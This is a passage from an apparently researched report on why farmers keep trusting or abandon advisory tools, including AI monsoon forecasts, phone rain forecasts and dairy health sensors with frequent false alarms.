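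Farmers may stop using an advisory tool because they have learned its advice. This can happen with a rule such as a spraying threshold, but not with rain forecasts, which keep changing. If a farmer stops asking a chatbot when to spray, a researcher could check whether she still follows the rule she learned from it. If she does, she has stopped using the tool without rejecting its advice.

### Farmers who keep a practice that does not pay

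Researchers have paid much less attention to farmers who persist with a technology that does them no good. They look like successes in an adoption survey, so a project has little reason to investigate them. The Malawian study offers limited evidence. Some farmers who had to replant after their maize failed to emerge kept practising conservation agriculture only because they hoped to receive government fertilizer subsidies. A village committee chairman said he had to practise it or people would think he opposed it. Another man was still practising it after five years, although his harvests remained miserable unless he bought fertilizer. He might have done worse with ordinary ploughing, so his case does not prove he should have stopped.

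Pride in modern equipment may also keep farmers using it. Uematsu and colleagues asked cotton growers to rate from 1 to 5 how important it had been to them to be at the forefront of agricultural technology. With each additional point, growers were about 12 percentage points more likely to have kept every precision technology they had adopted. Of the 21 growers who had dropped one, 13 gave this motive the lowest score. The researchers had expected growers who wanted the latest technology to be more patient with it even when it lost money. But they did not measure each grower's profits from the technology, so those who kept it may have done so because it was profitable.

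The reported quit rates are therefore a poor guide to which mistake is more common. Researchers can ask farmers who have stopped why they did so. But to find over-reliance, they would have to work out what a practice earned on each farm compared with the alternative, which even the farmer often does not know.

### Looking for the effect of a bad first season

None of these field studies isolates the effect of an early failure. Fujiie and colleagues link drought to shorter use of a technology, but a drought in the fourth season can end a farmer's use as surely as one in the first. The farmers in Hassen's study blamed failed trials for their quitting but did not say whether they would have continued if the same loss had come later. Farmers who have quit may also remember their failures better than their successes.

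Weather could provide a fairer comparison. Suppose many farmers take up the same rice variety the year before a drought, and many of their neighbours take it up in the drought year. Both groups go through the same drought, but only the first has already had a good season with the rice. If more of the second group quit, that would be evidence that an early failure does more harm than a later one. Researchers would still have to allow for the first group's extra year of practice, which may have helped their rice survive. They would also need to follow everyone from the first planting, because farmers who quit after one season often disappear from later surveys.

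*Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption?* (Gars and Ward, 2019) provides the best available evidence on farmers' first impressions, from an experiment with 451 rice farmers in Bihar, India. Each farmer had a bag of 100 blue and green beads but did not know how many there were of each color. In each of 14 rounds, the farmer drew five beads with replacement, then chose between a certain 20 rupees and a gamble that paid 40 rupees for a blue bead and less for a green one. Farmers could gradually learn from the draws how good the gamble was, much as they learn the value of a seed from successive harvests.

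Gars and Ward compared each farmer's choices with four rules: weighing all the draws equally, relying only on the first round, relying only on the latest round, or relying on whether the latest round was "good" (four or five blue beads) or "bad". The first-round rule fitted best for 29–39% of farmers, depending on the sample and on what the researchers assumed about attitudes to risk. Equal weighting fitted best for only 18–25%. With 72 blue beads in the bag, about one farmer in seven would draw mostly green ones in the first round. Any of them who judged by that round alone would underrate the gamble, however many blue beads they drew later.

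Besides first impressions, some farmers relied on the latest round. The two rules based on it together fitted best for 37–54% of farmers, who would tend to forget an early failure quickly and overreact to a recent one. Each farmer had to be matched to one of four rough rules, which may not describe any farmer accurately. Farmers who used the shortcuts were less likely to grow hybrid rice, which suggests that how people learn from beads is somewhat related to how they farm. But this result covers only whether farmers grew the hybrid, and does not show that a bad first harvest made them give it up.

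### Trying a seed again and trying an app again

Farmers' reasons for giving up seeds and methods apply only partly to AI advice. A rice variety is much the same from one year to the next, so what a farmer learned about it in 2004 was still useful in 2006. Experience with a chatbot goes out of date whenever its developer replaces the model. Pannell considers an improved version a good reason to promote an abandoned practice again. By that standard, operators may have reason to reconsider an abandoned advisory tool several times a year.

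Some tools are also much easier to try again. A Malagasy farmer who returns to SRI has to find weeks of extra labour before she learns anything, whereas the maize farmer can check a forecast without acting on it. If operators have some reason to look again, they should therefore find it easier to return to a forecast they abandoned early than to a farming method they gave up.

Farmers need labour and money to follow advice, even when the advice itself is free. A farmer whose household has to work in other people's fields one month may ignore a chatbot's correct advice to weed more because she has no labour to spare. An observer would record this as under-reliance, although she may trust the chatbot completely. If she follows a recommendation to use fertilizer, she also takes on its risks. When the rain fails and the seedlings burn, she has to decide whether to give up the fertilizer, the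 chatbot or both. The Ethiopian farmers tended to give up related technologies together. They had stopped using fertilizer on 65% of the plots where they had dropped improved seed, compared with 32% of plots overall. Poor soil or a distant plot may account for both decisions, but a farmer could similarly lose confidence in all of a chatbot's answers after one bad recommendation.

Anyone judging a farm chatbot by its number of users should also consider who counts them. In Telangana, leaders of the SRI programme insisted that farmers were still using the method widely, but Taylor and Bhasme could not find one who was. The organisations that ran the programme and their field staff had been paid according to the successes they recorded.

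## Wrong weather forecasts and what farmers did afterwards

Farmers find out within days whether a rain forecast was right. Forecast errors are also unpredictable, so researchers can compare farmers who happened to get a wrong forecast with those who happened to get a right one. Rain forecasts are therefore the closest thing to a field test of how early failures affect reliance.

The most thorough test took place among coffee growers in Karnataka, in southern India, who use forecasts to decide, for example, whether to irrigate before the plants flower or wait for showers. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) covers forecasting games that 1,212 growers played in 2023 and a study of a real forecast service with about 27,000 growers in 2024. Of the game players, 91% already received forecasts, but only about a third said they trusted them.

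### Games with honest odds

In one game, a grower advised an imaginary vendor on which of two villages to sell in. A tea seller, for example, does better in the rain, so a village with a 90% chance of rain was a better choice than one with a 60% chance. The grower picked a village and bet one to five points on it, each worth a rupee. The researchers then drew the weather at random using the stated odds, so a village with a 60% forecast stayed dry four times in ten.

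Growers picked the better village 87.5% of the time if the previous round's forecast had come true. If it had not, they did so about 3 percentage points less often, staked about 0.3 points less (from an average of 4.2), and scored 13% lower. This reaction was a small mistake, because the stated odds were accurate and every round had new forecasts, so a dry day in one round had no bearing on the next. Some of the caution may have come from losing points rather than from distrust, since a grower whose forecast failed had usually just lost her stake. That explains the lower stakes better than the worse choices of village.

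Surendra and colleagues then offered the growers a real forecast service by phone and used random-price bidding, as in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, to find out what each would pay. The average bid was 25.55 rupees ($0.30) a month. Growers who had met at least one false alarm in the games bid about 2.7 rupees (roughly 10%) less. Unforecast rain in the games made no clear difference. The imaginary forecasts had no connection with the service, so the lower bids suggest that a failure elsewhere can lower a farmer's opinion of a tool before she has used it.

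### A recorded call every five days

The service began in April 2024 for the game players and in July and August for two larger groups. Every five days, each grower received a recorded call with a rainfall forecast for the next five days, covering an area 18 kilometres across. The phone system logged who answered. Comparison villages received no forecasts.

After a false alarm, when the forecast had made rain more likely than not and none fell, growers were 9.2 percentage points less likely to answer the next call, from a base of about 61%. This is the 15% drop that Surendra and colleagues emphasise. The drop was 4.5 points when they compared each grower's calls only with that grower's other calls. Similar comparisons elsewhere in the paper give 8 to 10 points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Unforecast rain lowered the answer rate by about 3 points, but it was rare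 because most calls came during the monsoon.

Surendra and colleagues also expected early errors to matter more than late ones. In their model, a grower's trust τ moves after each forecast towards 1 if the forecast was right and towards 0 if it was wrong:

τₜ₊₁ = (1 − γₜ)τₜ + γₜaₜ, with γₜ = θ/t

Here a is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong, t counts the forecasts, and θ sets how fast the grower learns. With θ at 0.2, the value used in the simulations, the first forecast moves trust 20% of the way toward a, and the fifth moves it only 4%. After five forecasts, the first has a weight of 0.15 in the grower's trust, nearly four times that of the fifth. The maize farmer in the Beta model would give both forecasts equal weight.

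The calls fit the idea that a good start helps. The researchers compared growers whose first five forecasts were all correct with growers who had met an error among them, and allowed for how many correct forecasts each had received in total:

| Type of false alarm | Drop in answering after an early error | Drop in answering after five correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast, none fell | 12.9 points | 8.3 points |
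| Rain forecast, less fell than predicted | 8.2 points | 3.1 points |

A clean start thus reduced the drop after a completely dry spell by 36%. The comparison controls for total successes, so a learner who weighted every outcome equally would not behave this way. Because growers were free to ignore the calls, this is better evidence that order matters than most laboratory experiments provide.

This evidence is weaker than one would expect from 268,000 calls, because everyone in the same forecast area who started at the same time had the same run of good and bad forecasts. The three groups covered 8, 12 and 13 areas, so there were only about 33 different runs to compare. Areas with no early forecast errors may also have had steadier rain, or growers who differed in some other way.

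The lasting effect of a bad first forecast was small. Growers whose first forecast was a false alarm answered about 1 percentage point fewer of their later calls, from a base of 55%, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Those whose first forecast missed rain answered about 4 points fewer. Few growers seem to have abandoned the service because of its first mistake. More than 70% of the game players answered over half their calls up to mid-October. Calls continued even when growers didn't answer, so those who lost interest could easily start again.

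In a phone survey of about 500 growers, 54% of those whose latest forecast had been correct said they had used the service's forecasts for a farming decision in the past month. The share was 14.5 percentage points lower among those whose latest forecast had been a false alarm. This drop is proportionally larger than the drop in calls answered, which suggests that some growers kept listening but stopped acting on the forecasts. However, an error in the past few days could hardly have changed most of the decisions made over a month, so some of these growers had probably used the forecasts and no longer wanted to say so.

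The survey also measured trust and reliance separately. Growers whose first five forecasts were correct were 17 percentage points more likely to say they trusted the service, but no more likely to say they had used it. The estimate for use is very imprecise, so it doesn't rule out a real difference. Growers whose first forecast predicted more rain than fell were about 19 percentage points less likely to report using the service, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect.

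Growers with more to lose reacted more strongly to false alarms. Answering fell by an additional 3 points among those who disliked risk, 5 among those who grew arabica, which is more sensitive to weather than other coffee, and nearly 2 among those without working irrigation. Where rainfall had varied most since 2000, answering fell by 6 points, compared with 11 elsewhere. Surendra and colleagues see this as a sign that people exposed to climate change value forecasts more. Growers used to erratic rain may also know that their own guesses are poor and that an imperfect forecast is still the best advice they have.

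The study does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because nobody recorded which forecasts each grower followed. Among growers who skipped calls, under-reliance was probably the larger problem. The researchers had told the game players that past forecasts were right about rain in the coming week 92% of the time in one district and 96% in the other, so most of the ignored calls would have been worth hearing. Those percentages somewhat overstate the forecasts' skill, since anyone who predicts some rain in a monsoon week will usually be right.

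### Planting by a forecast that came true

A five-day forecast affects when a farmer irrigates or spreads fertilizer. A forecast of when the rainy season will start can affect how much land she plants and which crops she grows. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested a forecast of the monsoon's start in 250 villages in Telangana. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to a control group. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains.

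The researchers first asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when the monsoon might start. Some farmers expected it as much as four weeks earlier than others did. An early monsoon means a longer season and usually a better harvest, so those expecting one tended to invest more. In May 2022 the forecast was for an average start, in mid-June. This was bad news for the optimists and good news for the pessimists. Compared with farmers in the control villages who had held similar beliefs, those offered the forecast changed their plans as follows:

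| Monsoon the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on inputs | Chance of growing a cash crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −22% | −9% | +2 points |
| Average | −3% | −4% | +5 points |
| Late | +21% | +31% | +17 points |

Only the 22% cut and the increases in the bottom row are statistically significant, and the 21% figure only narrowly. Still, farmers clearly acted on a forecast they had never used before. They had reason to respect the research institute that delivered it, ICRISAT, which had worked in the region for 50 years.

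The monsoon arrived when forecast, so the experiment does not show what farmers do after a wrong forecast. In tests against weather from 1965 to 2015, the forecast was right about 73% of the time. If that rate holds, it would be wrong in 27% of first seasons, and 61% of farmers who used it for three seasons would see at least one wrong forecast (1 − 0.73³). The researchers told farmers that it had been within a week of the true start in 37 of the past 50 years, and correct in each of the past ten. A forecast that is right 73% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of ten successes in a row, so it had either improved or been lucky. A farmer who remembered only those ten years would have been badly surprised by a miss.

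A wrong forecast in 2022 would not have hurt all farmers equally. If the rains had come three weeks late, the pessimists' original expectations would have been right, but the forecast had led them to spend about $440 more on inputs, and they would have known to blame it. If the rains had come early, the optimists would have lost the crops they could have grown on the land they left unplanted. That loss is much harder to see, so they might have gone on trusting the forecast.

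Heavy flooding in July damaged crops in many of the villages, and the pessimists' extra spending brought them no clear increase in profit. Even so, farmers' trust in the forecast rose substantially over the season, and those affected by the flooding rated it 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the others. They seem to have understood that a forecast of when the rains will start doesn't cover floods. People may find it easier to judge advice fairly when it consists of one definite claim than when it is offered, like fertilizer, as a way to get a better harvest.

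### Odds for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues built the forecasting system, which they describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026). It combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European weather centre ECMWF, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. Every week, it estimated the probability that lasting rain would begin in each of the next four weeks.

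The forecasts gave probabilities because farmers with the same weather can have good reasons to act differently. Suppose planting at the first rain earns each of two neighbours $40 extra if the rain continues. If a dry spell follows, one loses $160 in dead seedlings, while the other, who has drought-tolerant seed, loses $60. The first should plant only if the chance of a dry spell is below 40/(40 + 160), or 20%, and the second only if it is below 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. At a 30% chance, the first should wait and the second should plant, so a message telling everyone to do the same thing would be wrong for one of them.

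Aitken and colleagues also wanted the forecasts to improve on what farmers could work out for themselves. A farmer who has seen no lasting rain by late June knows that the monsoon is late and must be due soon. In one part of central India, the historical calendar alone gives a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after June 26, but the chance rises to 42% once the calculation accounts for their not having begun yet. Beyond the first week, the AI models alone did not beat this reasoning. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Decision-oriented benchmarking of AI weather models for subseasonal monsoon onset forecasts* that most AI models outperformed historical averages about 15 days ahead but only matched them at about 30. The combined system did better, though it too was most accurate a week ahead. A new user who receives her first message a month before the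 rains therefore starts with the forecasts at their least accurate.

The first year went mostly well. The monsoon reached mainland India on May 24, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The system predicted the pause. Farmers who planted on news of the early arrival would have risked losing their seedlings in the dry weather. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more profitable crops because of the forecast. "I have increased trust in the forecast," he told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which helped run the programme. He is one satisfied user, chosen by the organisers, but a correct first forecast should increase trust in this way.

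Farmers in seven of the areas had a worse introduction to the forecasts, because the rains had already begun, by the researchers' own definition, before the first message went out. The messages continued until the weather service declared, under a different definition, that the monsoon had arrived. Those farmers may well have received odds on the start of rain that was already falling on their fields. Aitken and colleagues left these messages out of their accuracy figures because they are of little use for judging the model, but for a new user such a message is an early failure whatever its cause.

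### Whether percentages make errors easier to forgive

Giving a probability also changes what counts as an error. If a message gives a 60% chance of rain and the week stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound. If the 60% is accurate and the weeks are independent, two such weeks in a row will both be dry 16% of the time. A farmer who understood this would not hold one dry week against the service.

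Hearing a percentage chance of rain did not make the Karnataka growers more forgiving of false alarms. Surendra and colleagues randomly assigned some villages to forecasts that gave this percentage and others to forecasts that gave only an expected amount. After a false alarm, the answer rate fell by 9.8 points in the first group and 8.3 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Aitken and colleagues' argument for probabilities still stands, because it is about making better decisions, not about whether people will keep using a service after it has disappointed them.

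Many of the growers may not have known what the percentages meant. Among those who received no training in probability, only about 40% answered the researchers' test questions on it correctly, and only 16% correctly interpreted a weather forecast. A training video raised the share who answered the probability questions correctly by about 6 points but had no detectable effect on the share who interpreted the forecast correctly. The growers still did well in the market game, because they could choose the village with the higher chance of rain without knowing what "60%" refers to.

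The researchers also tried explaining the forecasts after the service had begun. Six extra recorded calls, two weeks apart, told growers that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten, and that forecasts are sometimes wrong. Growers who received these calls reacted less to errors, but they answered about 3 percentage points fewer forecast calls overall. In the fitted model, the change in the share of calls answered was

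−7.7 + 7.4 × (share of forecasts that were wrong)

in percentage points. This is negative at every possible error rate, even if all the forecasts were wrong. Surendra and colleagues suspect that people grew tired of the phone ringing. The result is a reason to put the explanation inside the forecast message, and it doesn't show that explaining is useless.

### A missed date in 2026

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department expanded its forecasts by launching an AI system that predicts the monsoon's arrival in 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, across 15 states and one territory. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the system gives weekly probabilities up to four weeks ahead, with an error of around four days. Until then, the department had predicted when the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala, then tracked its progress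 north. A senior official said in Informist Media's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* that the department had never given a date for a particular district or block.

The department still issued its Kerala forecast, but the 2026 forecast was wrong. It predicted that the monsoon would arrive on May 26, and the rains came on June 4 (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026). That was about five days beyond the stated four-day margin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). By August 21, 117 of the 262 districts listed as vulnerable to a weak monsoon were still short of rain (Hindustan Times, *Vast swathes of farmlands still short of rain despite late spells*, 2026).

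Neither fact shows that the block forecasts were wrong. Burlig and colleagues note that the monsoon's arrival date in Kerala has almost no correlation with its arrival elsewhere in India, and a dry season can follow a correctly forecast start date. There is no published evidence yet of how accurate the block forecasts were in 2026 or how farmers responded to them. But a farmer who got her first block forecast from the same department, in the same weeks as the missed Kerala date, could easily have trusted both forecasts less because of the miss. Karnataka growers made a less natural connection when they bid less for a real service after false alarms in a game.

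Local forecasts also make errors easier to notice. A farmer in Madhya Pradesh can check a date forecast for her block against her own field, which she cannot do with a date for Kerala. This will help her learn to rely on the new forecasts if they are good and find out sooner if they are poor.

### When a whole region gets the same wrong forecast

A wrong regional forecast usually affects all the farmers in an area, whereas a chatbot may give one farmer bad advice and her neighbours good advice. Suppose 50 farmers in a village try a new tool that is right 73% of the time. If each farmer's advice is right or wrong independently, about 36 will have a good first season and 14 a bad one. Those 14 can hear from the others that the tool is worth another try, as Ghanaian pineapple growers learned from one another's harvests. If all 50 receive the same seasonal forecast, there is a 73% chance that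 it is right for everyone in the first season and a 27% chance that nobody has a good result to share.

The 2025 Indian programme produced one forecast for each square of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, more than 200 kilometres on a side. It sent messages to 28 of these squares, an average of about 1.4 million farmers per forecast. Rain is patchy enough that a forecast can be right at one end of a square and wrong at the other, but the people a farmer talks to mostly live near her. About four in five of the surveyed Karnataka growers said they had shared forecasts with others, so a wrong forecast can also reach people who never signed up.

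Shared errors also limit what researchers can learn. Burlig and colleagues had 250 villages but only one forecast to test in 2022. A thousand more villages would have made their estimates of planting decisions more precise, but to learn what happens after a wrong forecast, they would need more years or several regions with separate forecasts.

Three older cases show the effects a regional failure can have, although none was an experiment. In February 1977, the US Bureau of Reclamation forecast a severe water shortage in the Yakima Valley, in Washington State. Farmers with junior water rights were to receive only 6% of their normal supply. Many drilled wells or took other expensive measures. They eventually received about 70%, and some went to court to recover their costs. Michael Glantz described the case in *Consequences and Responsibilities in Drought Forecasting* (1982). The farmers were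 harmed by following wrong advice, but their decision was reasonable. The forecast came from the agency that controlled the water, and they could have lost their orchards if they had waited to see whether it was right.

Before Zimbabwe's 1997–98 growing season, a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa, led forecasters to raise the odds of poor rains. By the time the forecast reached the public, many people took it to mean that drought was certain. Many farmers planted less, and banks cut back on farm loans, which could have hurt even farmers who ignored the forecast. Rainfall turned out close to normal in much of the country. In *Effective Seasonal Climate Forecast Applications* (2002), Anthony Patt and Chiedza Gwata listed credibility among the main obstacles to the use of seasonal forecasts by Zimbabwe's subsistence farmers.

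In Ceará, a dry state in north-eastern Brazil, forecasts lost credibility partly because of how the government used them. *The Use of Seasonal Climate Forecasting in Policymaking* (2002), by Maria Carmen Lemos, Timothy Finan and colleagues, describes the case. Politicians promoted the state meteorological agency's seasonal forecasts as a remedy for drought, although their skill was limited. One programme gave poor farmers good seed but released it only when the agency judged that the rainy season had truly begun. Farmers resented having to wait when they thought it was time to plant. Many also believed that a forecast of drought made it harder to get credit. They blamed the agency for all these problems, even those that had little to do with the accuracy of its forecasts.

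The agency's forecasts also gave probabilities for a large region, while farmers wanted to know whether it would rain on their own land. Farmers took these probabilities as promises about their own villages. Because rain in Ceará is so patchy, some villages were bound to be disappointed even when the regional forecast was sound.

Phone forecasts still cause the same confusion. Karnataka growers interviewed by Surendra and colleagues mistook district or block forecasts for village forecasts because some platforms labelled them with the village's name. One website's forecast for the town of Somwarpet was actually for an airport in the neighbouring state of Kerala. If that website forecast rain and none fell, a grower would have good reason to distrust the website, but she might conclude instead that nobody can forecast rain.

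## False alarms from dairy cow sensors

A dairy farmer can stop acting on a sensor system's health alerts without switching it off. Her cows still wear their collars and the software still lists the ones that may be ill, but she no longer checks them. The manufacturer would count her as a user, although the alerts no longer benefit her. She also stops finding out which alerts were false, because a false alarm, unlike a wrong rain forecast, becomes apparent only when someone examines the cow.

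### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 cows wear collars for ten days, which makes 1,000 cow-days, and a cow is ill on 10 of them. The system detects 80% of the illnesses and gives a false alarm on 5% of the healthy cow-days. That makes 8 true alerts and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only about 14% of the alerts are true. Most alerts are false even though the sensor is fairly good, because there are 99 healthy cow-days for every ill one.

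In general, if a share p of cow-days involve illness, the system catches a share s of the illnesses, and it gives a false alarm on a share f of healthy cow-days, then

share of alerts that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If illness were five times as common, 46% of the same system's alerts would be true, compared with fewer than 2% if illness were a tenth as common as it is.

Real systems can give a larger share of false alarms than the collar example. Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues, in *Discriminating between true-positive and false-positive clinical mastitis alerts from automatic milking systems*, analysed two years of alerts from a Dutch research farm where robots milked about 250 cows. Because nobody watches the milk during robotic milking, farmers depend on sensors to detect mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. The robots detected 70% of the recorded clinical cases, meaning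 those with visible changes to the milk or udder, and gave a false alarm at only 2.2% of the other milkings. Yet only 159 of their 11,156 alerts, or 1.4%, were true. At three minutes a check, an employee would have spent three and a half hours for each case found, compared with about 22 minutes in the collar example. The share of true alerts may be somewhat higher, because employees did not check every alert and any case they overlooked counted as a false alarm.

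Steeneveld and colleagues then tried to filter the list using details of each alert and the cow's history. Removing 35% of the false alarms also meant losing 10% of the true alerts. At those rates, about 2% of the remaining alerts would be true.

Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*, compared four brands of milking robot on 114 Bavarian farms, where technicians examined every cow. Depending on the brand, the robots flagged 61–78% of the cows with clinical mastitis and 8–21% of the others. This means 11–19% of flagged cows had clinical mastitis. No brand met the target of a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

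### Alerts that farmers believed but did not check

*On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (Eckelkamp and Bewley, 2020) recorded what farmers did with alerts on four commercial farms in Kentucky. For a year, 1,171 cows wore a leg tag that measured steps and lying time and a collar that measured eating time. The system listed a cow when any of these measures fell at least 30% below her average for the previous ten days. It produced 24,012 alerts, or about 16 per farm per day. The farmers believed 55% of the alerts but checked the cow after only 21%. They doubted 8% and never evaluated the remaining 37%, according to Eckelkamp in *Tech Tools for Dairy Profitability*.

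The farms differed greatly. Eckelkamp and Bewley, in *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, give these figures, from a slightly larger count of the same project's alerts:

| Farm | Believed, cow checked | Believed, cow not checked | Doubted | Never evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% | 4% | 52% |
| 2 | 7% | 45% | 10% | 38% |
| 3 | 28% | 32% | 20% | 20% |
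| 4 | 44% | 17% | 1% | 38% |

Doubt about the alerts does not explain why some farms checked more of them than others. Farm 3 doubted a fifth of its alerts and checked 28%, while Farm 1 doubted very few and checked almost none. Farmers who believed an alert accepted that the cow had eaten or moved less, but they did not necessarily think she was ill. Their reasons for not checking included that the change was too small to worry about, that they had no time, and that the weather, hoof trimming or a vet's visit could explain it.

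Over time, farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely. Repeated false alarms may have reduced their interest. But they also had to sort the alerts into categories for the researchers, and some may have tired of doing so.

They were more likely to believe an alert and check the cow when there were 20 or fewer alerts that day, during the working week, and when the cow had calved recently. The first two findings suggest that they were short of time. However, a heatwave could make many healthy cows eat less on the same day, so alerts may also be less likely to indicate illness on days when there are many of them.

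The alerts were poor enough to justify some neglect. Eckelkamp and Bewley found in *Precision dairy technology-generated health alert accuracy and disease prediction* that the alerts caught only 13–48% of recorded illnesses, depending on how the researchers matched alerts to illnesses. A farmer who checked every cow with an alert would still have had to watch the others for illness.

### Fifteen checks out of 421

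Dutch researchers also examined the cows that farmers had left unchecked. Henk Hogeveen (2013) describes the study in *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS*. The researchers visited seven farms with milking robots five times each, asked the farmer about that day's mastitis alerts, and then tested the milk of every cow on the list. Of 421 alerts, 254 (60%) came from udders without mastitis, 128 from subclinical cases and 39 from clinical ones.

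The farmers checked only 15 of the alerts, but 10 of those (67%) were clinical cases, compared with 9% of all the alerts. They did not detect the other 29 clinical cases. If checking counts as following the advice, under-reliance was 74% for clinical mastitis. Over-reliance was about 1%, because the farmers checked only 3 of the 254 alerts without mastitis.

These farmers found some form of mastitis in 12 of the 15 cases they checked, so in their experience their way of choosing which cases to check worked. They would learn of a missed case only if the cow became visibly worse, so a farmer could easily continue this way for years.

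Hogeveen does not know how much harm the missed cases did. The farmers may have found some a few days later, and some cows may have recovered without treatment. However, European rules require farmers to withhold visibly abnormal milk from sale, which they cannot do if they have not noticed it.

The Dutch farmers said they sometimes skipped cows that kept appearing on the list. This was reasonable if they were looking for clinical mastitis, which accounted for 13% of new alerts but only 5% of repeated ones. By contrast, 42% of 47 robot users in Bavaria said they checked a cow only after four or more warnings in a row (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection*). If the Dutch pattern holds in Bavaria, these farmers may be skipping the alerts most likely to be clinical cases, although four consecutive warnings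 are stronger evidence of illness than an occasional repeat.

### Distrust, triage and alerts with no remedy

Repeated false alarms can lead farmers to ignore alerts and lose trust in the system, according to *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production*. The evidence that distrust is the main reason farmers ignore alerts is weak. The Kentucky farmers doubted few alerts. In the Bavarian survey, 44% thought there were too many false alarms, but 68% agreed that they were very satisfied with how the robot detected mastitis. Fewer than half of the invited farmers completed the survey, and the invitation list would not have included farmers who had got rid of their robots because they were dissatisfied.

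The Dutch results fit better with farmers sensibly choosing which alerts to check. When 14% of alerts are true, checking them all is worthwhile only if finding a sick cow is worth more than about seven times the cost of a check. When 1.4% are true, it must be worth more than about 70 times that cost. The value also depends on the cow, since finding mild mastitis early is worth little if she is about to leave the herd. *How farmers make 'sense' from sensor data* (de Jong, Hempenius and van der Kamp), a presentation from the robot manufacturer Lely, lists recent disease and plans to cull the cow among the things farmers consider.

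Farmers may leave alerts unchecked because they lack time or because they judge them not worth checking. These explanations are hard to separate, because a farmer who is short of time has to choose which alerts to check, and one who expects little from an alert will not make time for it. Checking every alert would have meant looking at about 12 cows a day on each Dutch farm. In Bavaria, 80% of the farmers surveyed monitored the alert lists almost entirely alone. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some farms an extra worker and others a more accurate list of the same length.

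Sometimes a farmer believes an alert and has time to check but can do nothing useful about it. A fall in eating time, for example, does not identify a disease. A robot may correctly detect subclinical mastitis, but German guidelines restrict treatment during lactation to special cases. Eckelkamp and Bewley concluded that farmers will use only alerts they can act on.

### The factory setting

A sensor system sends an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold, which the manufacturer sets to begin with. One of the robot brands that Bausewein and colleagues tested flagged a cow when the electrical conductivity of her milk, which rises with mastitis, deviated by 20%, and another when it deviated by 35%. Farmers could change both settings. A lower threshold catches more illness but gives more false alarms. Three invented settings for the herd in the first example show how much this could matter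 to a new user:

| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | Illnesses missed | Share of alerts true | Chance that the first ten alerts are all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 9 | 149 | 1 | 6% | 56% |
| Middle | 8 | 50 | 2 | 14% | 22% |
| High threshold | 6 | 10 | 4 | 38% | 1% |

With the low threshold, the system misses only one illness in ten, but more than half of the farmers who checked their first ten alerts would find no sick cow. The high threshold gives a much better first impression, but it misses four times as many illnesses, which the farmer may not notice.

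The factory setting may also suit a different kind of farm. According to Penn State Extension's *Precision Livestock Farming* (2023), some companies used smaller European herds with outdoor access to design their alerts for recently calved cows. On a farm with 1,200 cows in indoor stalls next to the milking parlour, cows walk less and eat a different diet. Penn State Extension advises such a farm to change the threshold, since too many false alarms could lead the farmer to ignore the system.

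### Newer systems and trials of alert-led checks

More recent systems use AI to combine several measurements, but many of their alerts are still false. Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, followed 102 mastitis alerts on nine German farms in 2025. The alerts came from smaXtec, a commercial system in which a sensor inside the cow's stomach measures temperature and movement. Farm staff diagnosed clinical mastitis within four days in 40 cases (39%), although the researchers had expected 80%.

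A new customer's first experience could depend heavily on the farm. One farm reported eight alerts, all false, and another reported nine, all true. If every alert had a 39% chance of being true, the chance of nine true alerts in a row would be less than one in a thousand, so the difference between the farms is probably not just luck. Mastitis was much rarer on the first farm, and staff may also have differed in what they counted as a case.

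These farmers treated 39 of the 62 cows (63%) that triggered alerts but did not go on to develop clinical mastitis, mostly with anti-inflammatory drugs, though 7 received antibiotics. Some of this looks like over-reliance, but treatment may have prevented some cases, which would make those alerts useful, and all nine farms said they used at least one other method to verify alerts. The manufacturer had supplied the contact details of eight of the nine farms, so these farmers may have been unusually keen users.

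Machine learning may find more sick cows without making each alert more likely to be correct. On the Kentucky data, it raised the share of illnesses caught to 67–90%, but its false-alarm rate was 13–58%, compared with 3–9% for the original alerts. Even if the best figures in each range occurred together, and cows were ill on 1% of days, about 6% of the machine-learning alerts would be correct, compared with 14% of the original ones.

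A system with many false alarms can still pay for itself, especially in a herd with poor health. Pfrombeck and colleagues (2025), in *An economic evaluation of sensor-assisted health monitoring in dairy farming*, studied an older smaXtec sensor that had detected 30 of 70 mastitis cases on a research farm. Their model included the time farmers spend on false alarms. They estimated a gain of €23 to €119 per cow per year in a herd with poor health, and between a loss of €33 and a gain of €63 in a healthy one. The results depended strongly on assumptions about labour, and the benefits of earlier detection were estimated by nine vets.

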